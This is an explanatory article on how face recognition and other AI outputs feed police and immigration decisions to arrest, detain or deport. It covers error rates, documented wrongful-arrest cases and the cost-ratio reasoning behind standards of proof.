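# AI outputs in arrest, detention and deportation: how to handle unequal costs of error

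## How AI outputs lead to arrests, detention and deportation

Police forces and immigration agencies use artificial intelligence to help decide whom to stop, arrest, detain or deport. The software may compare faces, link records, score people for risk or sort tips from the public, and an officer then acts on the result. Stops, arrests, detentions and deportations are coercive, meaning that the state imposes them by force or the threat of force.

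These systems can point to the wrong person or fail to point to the right one. The first error can put an innocent person in jail for months. The second leaves a suspect at large for the time being, though police usually have other ways to find them. An overall accuracy figure gives both errors equal weight.

Courts and governments are still setting rules for police use of face recognition. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen US wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests that rest on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In the same week the British government promised a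 specific law on police face recognition and a watchdog that could seek court injunctions against forces that break the rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### A face search from picture to arrest

Suppose a shop's camera films a man stealing a phone and nobody there knows him. An investigator picks a still from the footage and uploads it to software that searches a database of known faces. The still is called the probe image, and the database is called the gallery. Britain's main gallery consists of photographs that police took of people in custody, so a thief whom the police have never detained is probably not in it. The Police National Database holds about 19 million of these photographs according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the search software, or over 16.5 million according to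 POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

The software locates the face in the probe image, turns its features into a numerical template and compares that template with those in the gallery. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which measures how closely the two templates match. On a scale from 0 to 1, a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 percent chance that the images show the same person. Interpreting the score that way would require calibration, a check of stated probabilities against known outcomes.

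Whoever runs the system also chooses a threshold, the score below which it returns no match. Some British police systems use 0.6, according to POST. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong matches but misses more right ones, and a lower threshold does the opposite. As long as the algorithm scores some pairs of strangers as more similar than some pairs of pictures of the same person, no threshold eliminates both errors. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding, deliberately or not, how many misses to accept in order to avoid one wrong match.

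The search returns the faces that meet the threshold as a candidate list, ranked by similarity, for a person to examine. A list of ten different people includes at least nine who did not steal the phone, and all ten are innocent if the thief is not in the gallery. In the year to March 2026, 74 percent of British searches returned at least one possible match, according to a figure from the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, cited in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. The figure does not show how many of those searches found the right person.

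In Britain, a trained operator then compares the candidates with the probe image and passes any match they confirm to an investigating officer, who reviews it together with the other evidence, according to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Both are judging faces that the software selected because they resemble the probe image, so the officer's agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two had started from different evidence.

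Official rules in Britain and the United States require police to investigate further after a search returns a match. British police must treat the result as intelligence, not evidence, and look for corroboration before they act on it. The American term is "investigative lead", meaning information that may direct an inquiry but does not prove identity. Corroboration is evidence that does not derive from the match. The investigator might check whether the candidate was in town that day, whether his height fits, whether his phone or car was near the shop, or whether a witness who saw the theft can identify him.

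If the case then looks strong enough, an American detective can submit a sworn statement to a judge and ask for an arrest warrant. The legal test is probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that this person committed this crime. Police in England can often arrest without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. By this stage, the paperwork may no longer include the score, the rank or the other faces on the list, in which case the judge sees only a name instead of the software's ranking. Officers then arrest the man and hold him in a cell while someone checks his story.

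People do not always carry out the steps that should follow the candidate list. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers who treated candidates as probable cause and skipped the independent investigation. New York's police ran about 26,000 searches, a third of them without a supervisor's check, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* (2026) reports that one man arrested after a search says he is eight inches taller than the suspect. British inspectors found that officers sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches, and that police did not always log their use of the software. Without a log, nobody can later work out why a person became a suspect.

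### Other outputs that lead to coercive action

In live face recognition, the gallery is a watchlist of people the police want to find, and the probe images are the faces of everyone who walks past a camera. When a score clears the threshold, officers nearby receive an alert and decide whether to stop the person. They have little time to corroborate the match beyond asking the person who they are. In a third variant, an officer uses a phone to photograph someone they are already dealing with and search the custody images on the spot. Two Welsh forces use this variant and London's Metropolitan Police is testing it. US immigration agents have a comparable app, Mobile Fortify.

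Record matching uses names, dates of birth or fingerprints to link entries in separate databases that appear to concern the same person. A false link can attach one person's warrant or deportation order to someone else, and a correct link to an outdated record can do the same damage. Risk scores use a person's history to estimate how likely they are to miss a hearing or offend again, and officials consult these scores when deciding whether to detain that person.

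Gunshot detection uses microphones around a district and software that classifies loud bangs, and weapon detection searches camera footage for objects that look like guns. Neither identifies anyone. An alert sends officers to a place where they expect an armed person, so whoever is there bears the consequences of an error. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) also describes software that alerts police when someone paces repeatedly at a known suicide spot, and software that follows a distinctive jacket through hundreds of hours of street footage.

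Language models came into use more recently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports people, uses commercial models to review and categorize tips, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Another ICE tool, ELITE, extracts information from criminal records and warrants. Errors here are hard to spot because a summary that confuses two people reads as smoothly as a correct one and may come without a score that would help the officer notice the mistake.

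### The scale of use

British police ran 291,341 searches of recorded images in the year to March 2026, according to the inspectorate. POST reports 252,798 searches for 2024. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the 2024 number was more than ten times that of 2019.

Police use of live facial recognition in England and Wales has grown rapidly since 2024. Forces deployed it 613 times between 2015 and September 2025, including 463 times in 2024 and 2025, according to a consultancy's analysis summarized in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025). The cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024. In London alone, they scanned 1.7 million in the first four months of 2026, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). During a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon,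 south London, over 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The government has since paid to triple the number of camera vans.

American figures are less complete because policing is split among thousands of agencies. The clearest federal numbers come from the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, which published an inventory of its AI systems in January 2026. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 238 uses, 86 of them in law enforcement. Customs and Border Protection accounts for 49 of these and ICE for 29.

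The department classes 35 of the 86 as "high-impact", meaning their output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, and these systems are subject to stricter risk management. Across all its active systems, however, the department exempted 46 that federal rules presume to be high-impact, usually arguing that the software only supports a decision. FedScoop reports that ELITE was exempted because its output is limited to address data. That reasoning is weak when officers use an address to decide which home to visit.

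### The two errors

A false positive occurs when the system flags a person who is not the one sought or who does not have the status alleged, such as being in the country unlawfully. A false negative, or miss, occurs when the system fails to flag a person it should have flagged. For a decision to arrest, the possibilities are these:

| | The system flags the person | The system does not flag the person |
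|---|---|---|
| **Police should arrest this person** | True positive: police can arrest the right person | False negative: the person stays free unless police find them another way |
| **Police should not arrest this person** | False positive: police may arrest an innocent person | True negative: the person goes on their way |

In a criminal inquiry, the software mostly helps identify someone. An immigration officer considering deportation must also know whether that person has a right to stay, and even a correct face match cannot settle this if it leads to a faulty record.

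In 2024–25, London's live facial recognition cameras produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were true and ten false. Nobody can directly count the people on the watchlists whom the cameras missed, because the system deletes every face it does not match. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm and found an 89 percent chance of identifying someone on the watchlist, according to *Police use of facial recognition*. If that rate held on the street, about 255 more people on the watchlists walked past without an alert.

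A true positive does not always justify an arrest either. The 2,067 true alerts led to 962 arrests. The Home Office reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. The other 79 had been identified correctly, but the police had no breach to arrest them for.

### Error rates, costs and checks

In public debate, people often conflate three separate questions: how often a system errs, what harm each error does, and who is in a position to catch it.

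The false alert rate can be calculated in more than one way. The ten false alerts in London were 0.0003 percent of the faces scanned, or about one in 330,000, but one in 208 of the alerts. The rate per face scanned matters to a passer-by, while somebody an officer has just stopped would care about the rate per alert.

The accuracy figure for the national database search has a similar limit. The search returns the right person over 99 percent of the time when that person is in the gallery, but this figure measures only misses, not how many innocent people appear on the lists. In the same laboratory tests, the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in a limited set of circumstances.

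The harm an error causes depends on what officers do with the output. A false alert may lead to someone being stopped in the street for a few awkward minutes, while the same mistake behind an arrest warrant can put them in jail for months. The harm from misses also varies, since failing to spot a missing child is much worse than failing to spot a shoplifter. The cost ratio, meaning how many misses are as bad as one false positive, therefore changes with the coercive action even when the software and error rates stay the same.

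To catch an error, the operator can compare two pictures, the detective can look for an alibi, and the judge can review what the detective wrote down. The suspect is usually the best informed because he knows where he was, but police may not ask him until they have arrested him. In the Kentucky case, prosecutors dropped the charges only after the man showed that he had not been at the bank.

The British government first responded to the finding of demographic bias by ordering a new algorithm. In the meantime, it reissued training and guidance and gave an assurance that manual checks by operators and investigators would catch errors. Such checks do not reduce the algorithm's error rates. Inspectors also later found excessive reliance on matches, which makes the assurance hard to accept as it stands.

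An output can thus be accurate on average and still be unfit to justify locking someone up. If a search tool's top candidate were the right person nine times out of ten, the tool would be excellent for deciding whose file to open first, since a wrong guess wastes an hour. But arresting people on its output alone would jail one innocent person for every nine guilty ones. Even if the top candidate were right 99 times out of 100 whenever a British search returned a match, arresting on the match alone would still produce about 2,000 wrongful arrests a year.

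## Documented wrongful arrests and what failed in each

In the best-documented wrongful arrests, police usually had a facial recognition match and a second piece of evidence that seemed to confirm it, such as a witness who picked the same person from a set of photographs or a detective who thought two pictures looked alike. But the second piece of evidence depended on the match, and contrary evidence was already in the file or easy to get.

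Much of the detail comes from lawsuits, so it gives one side. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, has represented three of the four people whose cases follow. Its complaints also quote what police wrote at the time, and those parts are harder to dispute.

### Robert Williams, Detroit

On October 2, 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. He was there for two minutes, wearing a baseball cap and mostly facing away from the overhead cameras. A salesperson talked to him face to face for about 25 seconds. The city's police did nothing for five months and then began their investigation with a facial recognition search, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for Williams in a suit that Detroit has since settled.

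A detective chose a still from the footage, and the Michigan State Police ran the search. They sent back an "Investigative Lead Report" naming Robert Williams, with a prominent warning that it was neither a positive identification nor probable cause. The report included no similarity score and no other candidates, and Detroit police asked for neither. The matching photograph came from an expired driver's license. The state also had a newer photograph of Williams, but the software had not returned it as a likely match. This was a reason for doubt, though not proof of an error, because two photographs of the same man can score quite differently.

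A second detective took over and tried to show a photo lineup to people who had been in the store, but Shinola did not want to force its employees to appear in court. He turned instead to a security consultant who had never seen the thief in person and knew him only from the same video. Another detective told her that face recognition had already produced a match. While the investigating detective stood nearby, she compared the six photographs with a still she had brought and picked Williams. In effect, she repeated the software's task with the same bad picture and fewer faces to choose from.

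The detective wrote his warrant request that day. He reported a face recognition "hit" and the consultant's identification, but did not mention that she was no eyewitness, that the still was blurry or that the license had expired. He also left out that he believed the thief had robbed other shops, and that police had a license plate from those thefts with no connection to Williams. A sergeant from the timekeeping office, who had no investigative experience, approved the request. A prosecutor and a magistrate also approved it, without receiving the video. By then Detroit required a second trained examiner to review each match, but the rule did not cover searches made before April 2019, so nobody reviewed this match.

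Officers arrested Williams in his driveway on January 9, 2020, in front of his wife and two small daughters. They never asked where he had been during the theft, when he was driving home from work outside Detroit. The next day, two investigators questioned him about other thefts and showed him the still. He held it next to his face, and they realized he was not the man in it. They had no authority to release him, so he spent about eight more hours in a cell, for a total of roughly 30 hours in custody. Prosecutors dismissed the charge two weeks after the arrest.

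James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, publicly called the investigation "clearly sloppy" and admitted that the image was blurry. He also guessed that the software, used alone, would misidentify people 96 percent of the time. If he believed the error rate was even close to that, his department had good reason to require independent evidence before an arrest.

### Robert Dillon, Florida

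Dillon's suit is pending, and the details below are his allegations except where police records or statements are quoted. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him on November 2, 2023. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage as it played on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe these photographs became the probe images.

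A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the facial recognition search for the smaller Jacksonville Beach department. The investigating officer's notes record the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The figure is a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the person in the image. The sergeant allegedly gave the department no other candidates or scores, and no caution about the image.

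The officer phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon recalls telling him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and that skin cancer had left him with a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer answered that he was convinced it was him. In the following month two more pieces of evidence arrived:

- The restaurant's manager looked at six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure" about Dillon's. She had been busy during the incident and had not seen or heard all of it. She knew the suspect as a regular customer.
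- An analyst searched license plate readers for Dillon's two vehicles. Neither had appeared anywhere in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

The plate search proves little by itself, since Dillon could have come in another car or by a road without readers. The manager's statement weakens the case against Dillon. If she could recognize the suspect because he was a regular at the restaurant, he was very unlikely to be someone who lived a 600-mile round trip away. The officer could have settled the matter with the restaurant's older footage or its mobile order records. He allegedly requested neither, and nobody showed the girl any photographs.

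After six months without an entry in the case record, the officer applied for a warrant. He cited the software's 93 percent match and said the manager had picked the same man. According to the complaint, he left out the regular customer, the distance, the plate search, the phone call and the quality of the image. No supervisor in his department reviewed the match or the application. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

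A deputy arrested Dillon at home on August 26, 2024. He spent the night in custody and put up $1,500 and the title to his truck to get out. He hired a lawyer and pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors dropped the charges on October 24. That was 59 days after the arrest, although the complaint gives the figure as 69. The complaint does not give the prosecutors' reason for dropping the charges.

Each of the three agencies placed responsibility for the failure elsewhere. The Jacksonville Beach police responded only that the State Attorney's Office decides whether a warrant request goes ahead. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose sergeant had run the search, said that if an officer offered him a face match as probable cause, he would "probably kick you out of my office." The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which operates a face database shared by agencies across Florida, said the officer was wrong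 to base probable cause solely on the search.

The last criticism also leaves out the lineup the officer used to build the case. Under his department's policy, face matches were "strictly investigative leads" and officers had to make their own identification, but the policy didn't define what would count as one. An officer could run a lineup and sincerely believe that he had complied.

### Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma and Maryland

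Police obtained warrants for Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who had never been to Maryland, without holding a lineup. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU described her case in April 2026. In December 2019 and January 2020, a woman impersonated bank customers at branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the impostor to Crimedex, a mailing list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photograph.

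Information about the name's source was then lost as the name passed from one office to the next. The bank investigator told police in Montgomery County that face recognition had produced it, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that the woman had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County case. To them, an unverified match from an unknown system looked like another force's finding. No detective had a score, a candidate list or the name of the software.

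The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked similar. They did not try to find out where Williams had been. Her location-tagged social media posts placed her in Oklahoma, where she spent that Christmas with her family. One of the frauds also involved a check made out to a name unconnected with the accounts, and nobody investigated that name. According to Yu and Wessler, police concealed their use of face recognition from the court when applying for a warrant.

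Williams was accompanying her daughter on a food delivery on June 23, 2021, when guards at a military base in Oklahoma checked her identification and found the warrants. She spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma awaiting extradition and then in two Maryland counties. In December, once no charges remained, the jail released her onto the street without a phone or money, halfway across the country from home. She had lost her job. The ACLU published her account the same day it wrote to the three police departments, so the account includes no reply from them.

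### Jason Killinger, Reno

In the fourth case, the officer, the suspect and the contrary evidence were all in the same room. Killinger, a truck driver, stopped at the Peppermill casino in Reno on September 17, 2023. The casino's software flagged him as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Security staff called the police, and the officer who came was told it was a "100% match".

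Killinger had a driver's license with his photograph and a different name on it. He says he also offered a pay stub and his vehicle registration. In body-camera footage quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, the officer allows that Killinger might have a lookalike, but then reasons that the casino's picture, the license and Killinger himself all show one person with two identities. The officer suspected that someone at the state's motor vehicle department had helped Killinger get a false license. Because he had accepted the match as certain, he could treat every genuine document as further evidence of fraud.

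Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer phoned his sergeant about the conflict between the software and the license. The sergeant told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish his identity. The fingerprints cleared Killinger after about half a day in detention and several hours in handcuffs that he says injured his shoulder. Fingerprinting was a good check, but the sergeant used an arrest to carry it out, over an offense no more serious than trespassing.

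In a January 2026 deposition, the officer took responsibility, testifying that a face match needed corroboration and that he had none. He also testified that the department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification. In court filings, the city's lawyers have described the casino's software as "so reliable" that officers asked for the casino's help in identifying suspects. The city is not answering journalists' questions about the case.

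In March 2026, federal judge Miranda Du ruled that the officer had qualified immunity for the arrest itself. This immunity protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. She let Killinger add the city as a defendant, and his other claims against the officer, including fabrication of evidence and excessive force, continue. The casino has settled. The suit was still open in October, when Burt (2026) wrote in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that the city's liability depends on how it trained its officers.

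### Failures by stage

| Stage | Robert Williams | Robert Dillon | Kimberlee Williams | Jason Killinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe image** | Dark and blurry, face under a cap | Allegedly a photo of a screen, face in shadow | Bank camera still, quality unknown | Casino camera, quality unknown |
| **How police heard of the match** | A lead, with no score | "93% match" | A name from a mailing list | "100% match" |
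| **Officer's own comparison** | Not recorded | "Convinced" it was him | The only confirmation | Thought all the pictures showed one man |
| **Lineup** | Shown to a non-eyewitness | Shown to a manager who saw only part of the incident | None | None |
| **Alibi or other contrary evidence** | Never asked | Heard and set aside | Never checked | Treated as fraud |
| **What the judge learned** | A "hit", without its weaknesses | The score, without the contrary evidence | Nothing about face recognition | No warrant sought |

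In all four cases, either no one checked the match against facts about the person's life, or someone did and disregarded the result. Robert Williams and Kimberlee Williams were jailed on matches that police received without a score, so a wrongful arrest does not require a high one. Better cameras would not have prevented all four arrests, since nobody has blamed a poor image for Killinger's.

Yu and Wessler list fourteen people whom American police are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested after a false match, including these four. At least seven of the arrests followed a lineup built around a candidate the software had picked for resembling the culprit. In others, including Kimberlee Williams's, the only check was a police officer's visual comparison.

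Some of the fourteen had bodies that did not match the suspect's. Michael Oliver, arrested in Detroit in 2019, had tattoos covering his arms. Porcha Woodruff, arrested there in 2023, was eight months pregnant. Trevis Williams, the New York man mentioned earlier, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. A face search does not use these differences, so they can still rule out someone whose face resembles the suspect's.

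Police also appear not to have checked whether four of the fourteen people, who lived far from the crimes, could have been there. US Marshals arrested one of them, Angela Lipps, in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant obtained by police in Fargo, North Dakota. Another, Randal Quran Reid, was arrested in Georgia for a crime in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else, and he spent ten days in jail.

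This pattern probably makes wrong matches look easier to catch than they are. People get onto the list by convincing others of their innocence, which is much easier for someone who was two states away or visibly pregnant. A man who lives three streets from the robbery, was alone that evening and has a similar build to the robber may be just as innocent but never be able to show it.

Most of the people on the list are Black. Yu and Wessler link this to studies that found higher false match rates for people of color, but from fourteen cases we cannot tell how much of it comes from the software's errors and how much from police decisions about whom to search for and whom to arrest.

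### Why the counts differ and give no error rate

Published totals of wrongful arrests depend partly on their date. Yu and Wessler counted fourteen in April 2026. By July, the ACLU's complaint for Dillon referred to fifteen, after Jalil Richardson's case became public in June. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had supplied Dillon's name, had Richardson brought from North Carolina over a car theft, and he spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Biometric Update called Killinger's arrest "at least the twelfth".

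The number of wrongful arrests also depends on which cases qualify. A private casino ran the search in Killinger's case and an unidentified member of a mailing list ran it in Kimberlee Williams's, so a count limited to police searches would omit both. The Dillon complaint describes Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville detectives arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015 after a search in which the software gave the match a low confidence score. Lynch maintained that the match was false but could not get enough information before trial to challenge it. The ACLU's list of fourteen omits both Lynch and Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man in the Kentucky case, who was arrested in 2024 according to ID Tech, so it is incomplete even for cases that reached a court.

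Wrongful arrests can also take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams's arrest was first publicly reported nearly five years after it happened, and Christopher Gatlin's, in St. Louis in August 2021, more than three years after. Until about 2030, a low count of known wrongful arrests from 2025 or 2026 would be little evidence that few occurred.

Many cases may never surface. A defendant cannot blame a face search that nobody disclosed, and someone who accepts a plea bargain is unlikely to learn of it later. Agencies have little incentive to record their own mistakes. A news article listed in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm involving AI, describes testimony by a Reno detective who had concluded that Killinger was wrongly jailed. She said she was ordered not to write a report.

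False leads that end before an arrest leave even less of a record. If the officer who phoned Dillon had believed him, the match would still have been wrong, but no list of wrongful arrests would include it. The complaint alleges that the officer never documented the call.

Calculating an error rate also requires the total number of searches, matches or arrests, and few American agencies publish any of these totals. The ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026), the first version of Dillon's suit, puts searches of Florida's shared database at more than 8,000 a month and alleges that the sheriff's office that runs it does not internally audit its accuracy. The amended suit no longer names that office as a defendant.

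At that pace, Florida alone would have run over 600,000 searches during the six and a half years the ACLU's list covers. With fourteen known wrongful arrests, that is fewer than one per 40,000 searches. This low rate is not evidence that wrongful arrests are rare, because the fourteen include only the mistakes that became public, and the 600,000 include searches that produced no useful match and searches police never acted on.

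Killinger's suit alleges thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches in Reno, and the officer has said that he made up to hundreds himself. These numbers do not show how many people were misidentified, because an arrest can be unlawful for lack of corroboration even when police arrest the right person. To count misidentifications, a department would have to log every search, record which ones led to a stop or an arrest, and note how each person was confirmed or cleared.

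## How much worse a wrongful detention is than a missed suspect

Suppose a police department did keep those records, and they showed that a certain kind of face match was right 85 percent of the time. The department would still have to decide whether 85 percent is enough to arrest someone, which depends on how bad it is to jail the wrong person compared with failing to catch the right one. The cost ratio is the number of misses that would be as bad as one false positive.

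### From a cost ratio to a required probability

Let *a* be the cost of a false positive and *b* the cost of a miss, in any unit that suits both, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that this is the person the police want. If they act, they are wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *a*. If they hold off, the expected cost is *p* × *b*. Acting is better when the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

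*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If a wrongful detention is as bad as a missed suspect, police should arrest whenever the probability that they have the right person is above 0.50. If a wrongful detention is ten times as bad, the probability must be above 10/11, or about 0.909. If it is a hundred times as bad, the probability must be above 100/101, or about 0.990. At ten to one, a match that is right 85 percent of the time does not justify an arrest, because the expected harm of arresting is equal to 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 missed suspects, while the expected harm of waiting is equal to 0.85.

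This required probability differs from the threshold in face recognition software, which applies to a similarity score, not to *p*. Software can also give no answer, a third option with its own harms.

The law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in a 1968 article, *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, his version says a jury should convict if the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of a wrongful acquittal and Di is the harm of a wrongful conviction. This is the same rule with different letters. The rule assumes that someone can put numbers on both harms and compare a harm to one person with a harm to another.

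The number of guilty people who go free for every innocent person in jail depends partly on how likely the suspects are to be guilty, so a cost ratio of ten to one does not mean that ten go free for every one wrongly jailed. If police have 100 suspects, each 95 percent likely to be guilty, under the rule they should arrest everyone, and about five innocent people go to jail while no guilty suspect goes free. If each suspect is instead 85 percent likely to be guilty, under the same ratio they should arrest nobody, and about 85 guilty people stay free for the time being.

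Several scholars have criticized Kaplan for counting only the errors. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, defends this approach for trials, arguing that convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent both fully achieve justice. According to *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, legal scholars still disagree about how desirable each of the four possible outcomes is.

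Günther's defense works less well for an arrest, because no court has yet found the person guilty. If acting against the right person also does harm, *c*, the required probability becomes *a* / (*a* + *b* − *c*). With *a* = 10, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, it rises from 0.909 to 0.952. Once *c* is as large as *b*, police should not act even if they are certain. In an armed dawn raid over a stolen phone, *c* might be nearly as large as *b*.

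### How courts have weighed the two errors

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone gave the law its best-known ratio for comparing errors when he wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer." Günther shows how the length of a sentence could produce the same ratio. If every three years in prison adds one unit of severity, a 30-year sentence for murder makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. A shorter sentence gives a lower ratio, so someone who accepts ten to one for murder need not accept it for shoplifting.

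American courts set the ratio without numbers, through standards of proof. In the case behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970), a New York judge had to decide whether a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that he more likely than not had done it. When a lawyer pointed out that this was not proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the judge agreed but still found against the boy, replying that the statute required a preponderance "and a preponderance it is." The boy faced up to six years of confinement. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a child accused of a crime is entitled to the same standard of proof as an adult.

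Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed, citing Kaplan's article and giving a similar explanation. He wrote that the standard of proof affects how often each error occurs, so the choice of standard should reflect "the comparative social disutility of each." In a dispute over money, a mistake in favor of one side is generally no worse than one in favor of the other, so the cost ratio is one. In a criminal trial, he argued, society considers convicting an innocent person far worse than letting a guilty one go.

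In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court used Harlan's account of what a standard of proof is for to justify an intermediate standard. A mother had asked a court to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. The justices held that he should not have to share the risk of error equally with the state when a mistake would hurt him much more than the state. But they required only "clear and convincing" evidence, not proof beyond a reasonable doubt. They reasoned that doctors and relatives would have repeated chances to notice a wrongful commitment, and that leaving a seriously ill person untreated harms that person too. They also doubted that psychiatrists could ever prove someone dangerous beyond a reasonable doubt.

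The chance of correction makes a false positive less harmful, and the harm to an untreated patient makes a miss worse, so both could justify a lower standard of proof. The weakness of psychiatric evidence could not, because if the standard depends on the harm from each kind of error, weak evidence is a reason to act less often, not to demand less proof. The argument from correction also depends on how quickly someone reviews the case. Kimberlee Williams, the Oklahoma grandmother, was in jail for six months before anyone corrected the mistake.

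The Court had already chosen the middle standard for deportation in *Woodby v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1966). It refused to let the government banish a resident "upon no higher degree of proof than applies in a negligence case." One of the two cases it decided that day depended on a doubtful identification of a man named Sherman, who had come from Poland in 1920, aged 14. The government alleged that he had traveled to Spain in the 1930s on a passport in the name of Samuel Levine and then re-entered the country unlawfully. Its witness at first could not identify Sherman, later thought he had known him in Spain as "Sam Levine," and admitted that he might be mistaken. The Court sent the case back for a decision under the middle standard.

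The Supreme Court has never said what probability the "clear and convincing evidence" standard for deportation requires. *Comment on Laudan* (Koppl, 2018) reports that the philosopher Larry Laudan puts it at around 70 percent. If he is right, the standard implies that a wrongful deportation is only about 2.3 times as bad as a failure to deport (0.7 divided by 0.3). That is hard to reconcile with the Court's description of deportation as a source of "drastic deprivations." The standard also applies only to the facts behind the final deportation order, so the government can arrest and detain someone on weaker evidence.

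In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a man argued that the government should have given him a hearing before stopping his disability benefits. The Court told judges deciding which checks should come before such a decision to consider the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrongful deprivation and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the safeguard's cost. Eldridge lost, but the government can repay benefits it withheld by mistake, which it cannot do with time spent in jail.

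The same test works well for face matches. Suppose one in ten people police are about to arrest is the wrong person, and checking work or phone records would clear half of those. Twenty checks would then prevent one wrongful arrest. If each check takes an hour, twenty hours is a small amount of work to prevent a wrongful arrest.

### Why an arrest takes less proof than a conviction

Probable cause, the American test for an arrest, is a much lower standard than any of these. Courts have declined to attach a percentage to it, but it doesn't require guilt to be more likely than not. If an officer may arrest someone who is 40 percent likely to be guilty, the implication is that a wrongful arrest is only about two-thirds as bad as a missed suspect (0.4 divided by 0.6). Among people arrested at exactly that level, six in ten would be innocent.

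There are good reasons for a low standard at this stage. Police often have to act before they have gathered the evidence, and a suspect who gets away may destroy some of it. An arrest can be short, and a prosecutor, a judge and perhaps a jury still have to review the case. If police needed proof beyond a reasonable doubt to arrest anyone, they could seldom hold a suspect they had just caught running from a burglary.

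These reasons depend on the arrest being short and the later checks working. American law doesn't require stronger proof of guilt to jail someone until trial than to arrest them, although a judge separately decides on bail. Robert Williams spent about 30 hours in custody and Kimberlee Williams about six months, but both warrants required only probable cause. A match can fail even this low test, as the Kentucky ruling on uncorroborated AI conclusions shows, but a match plus a weak lineup may pass it and keep an innocent person in jail until the case ends.

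### Measuring jail against crime

Judges and philosophers can choose a cost ratio by intuition, but researchers can also ask people what they would rather endure. Stevenson and Mayson did this in an online survey for *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, to find out how dangerous someone must be for pretrial detention to prevent more harm than it causes.

Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. Next they made a series of choices between the two. If someone preferred a month in jail to being the victim of a burglary, for example, the next question raised the month to a year. Finally, they stated how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. They did this for burglary, robbery and serious assault.

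The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, the authors' summary in The Appeal, reports that nearly a third of the sample said they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and another third that they or a loved one had been the victim of a crime. The medians in these groups were almost identical to the overall medians.

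Respondents had to imagine both experiences happening to themselves. In an interview for the University of Virginia School of Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, Stevenson explained that if the question were about a stranger in jail, people would assume the stranger had done something bad and discount his suffering. Asking about themselves makes the survey more useful for mistaken arrests, because an innocent person whom the software picks out is in much the same position as the respondents.

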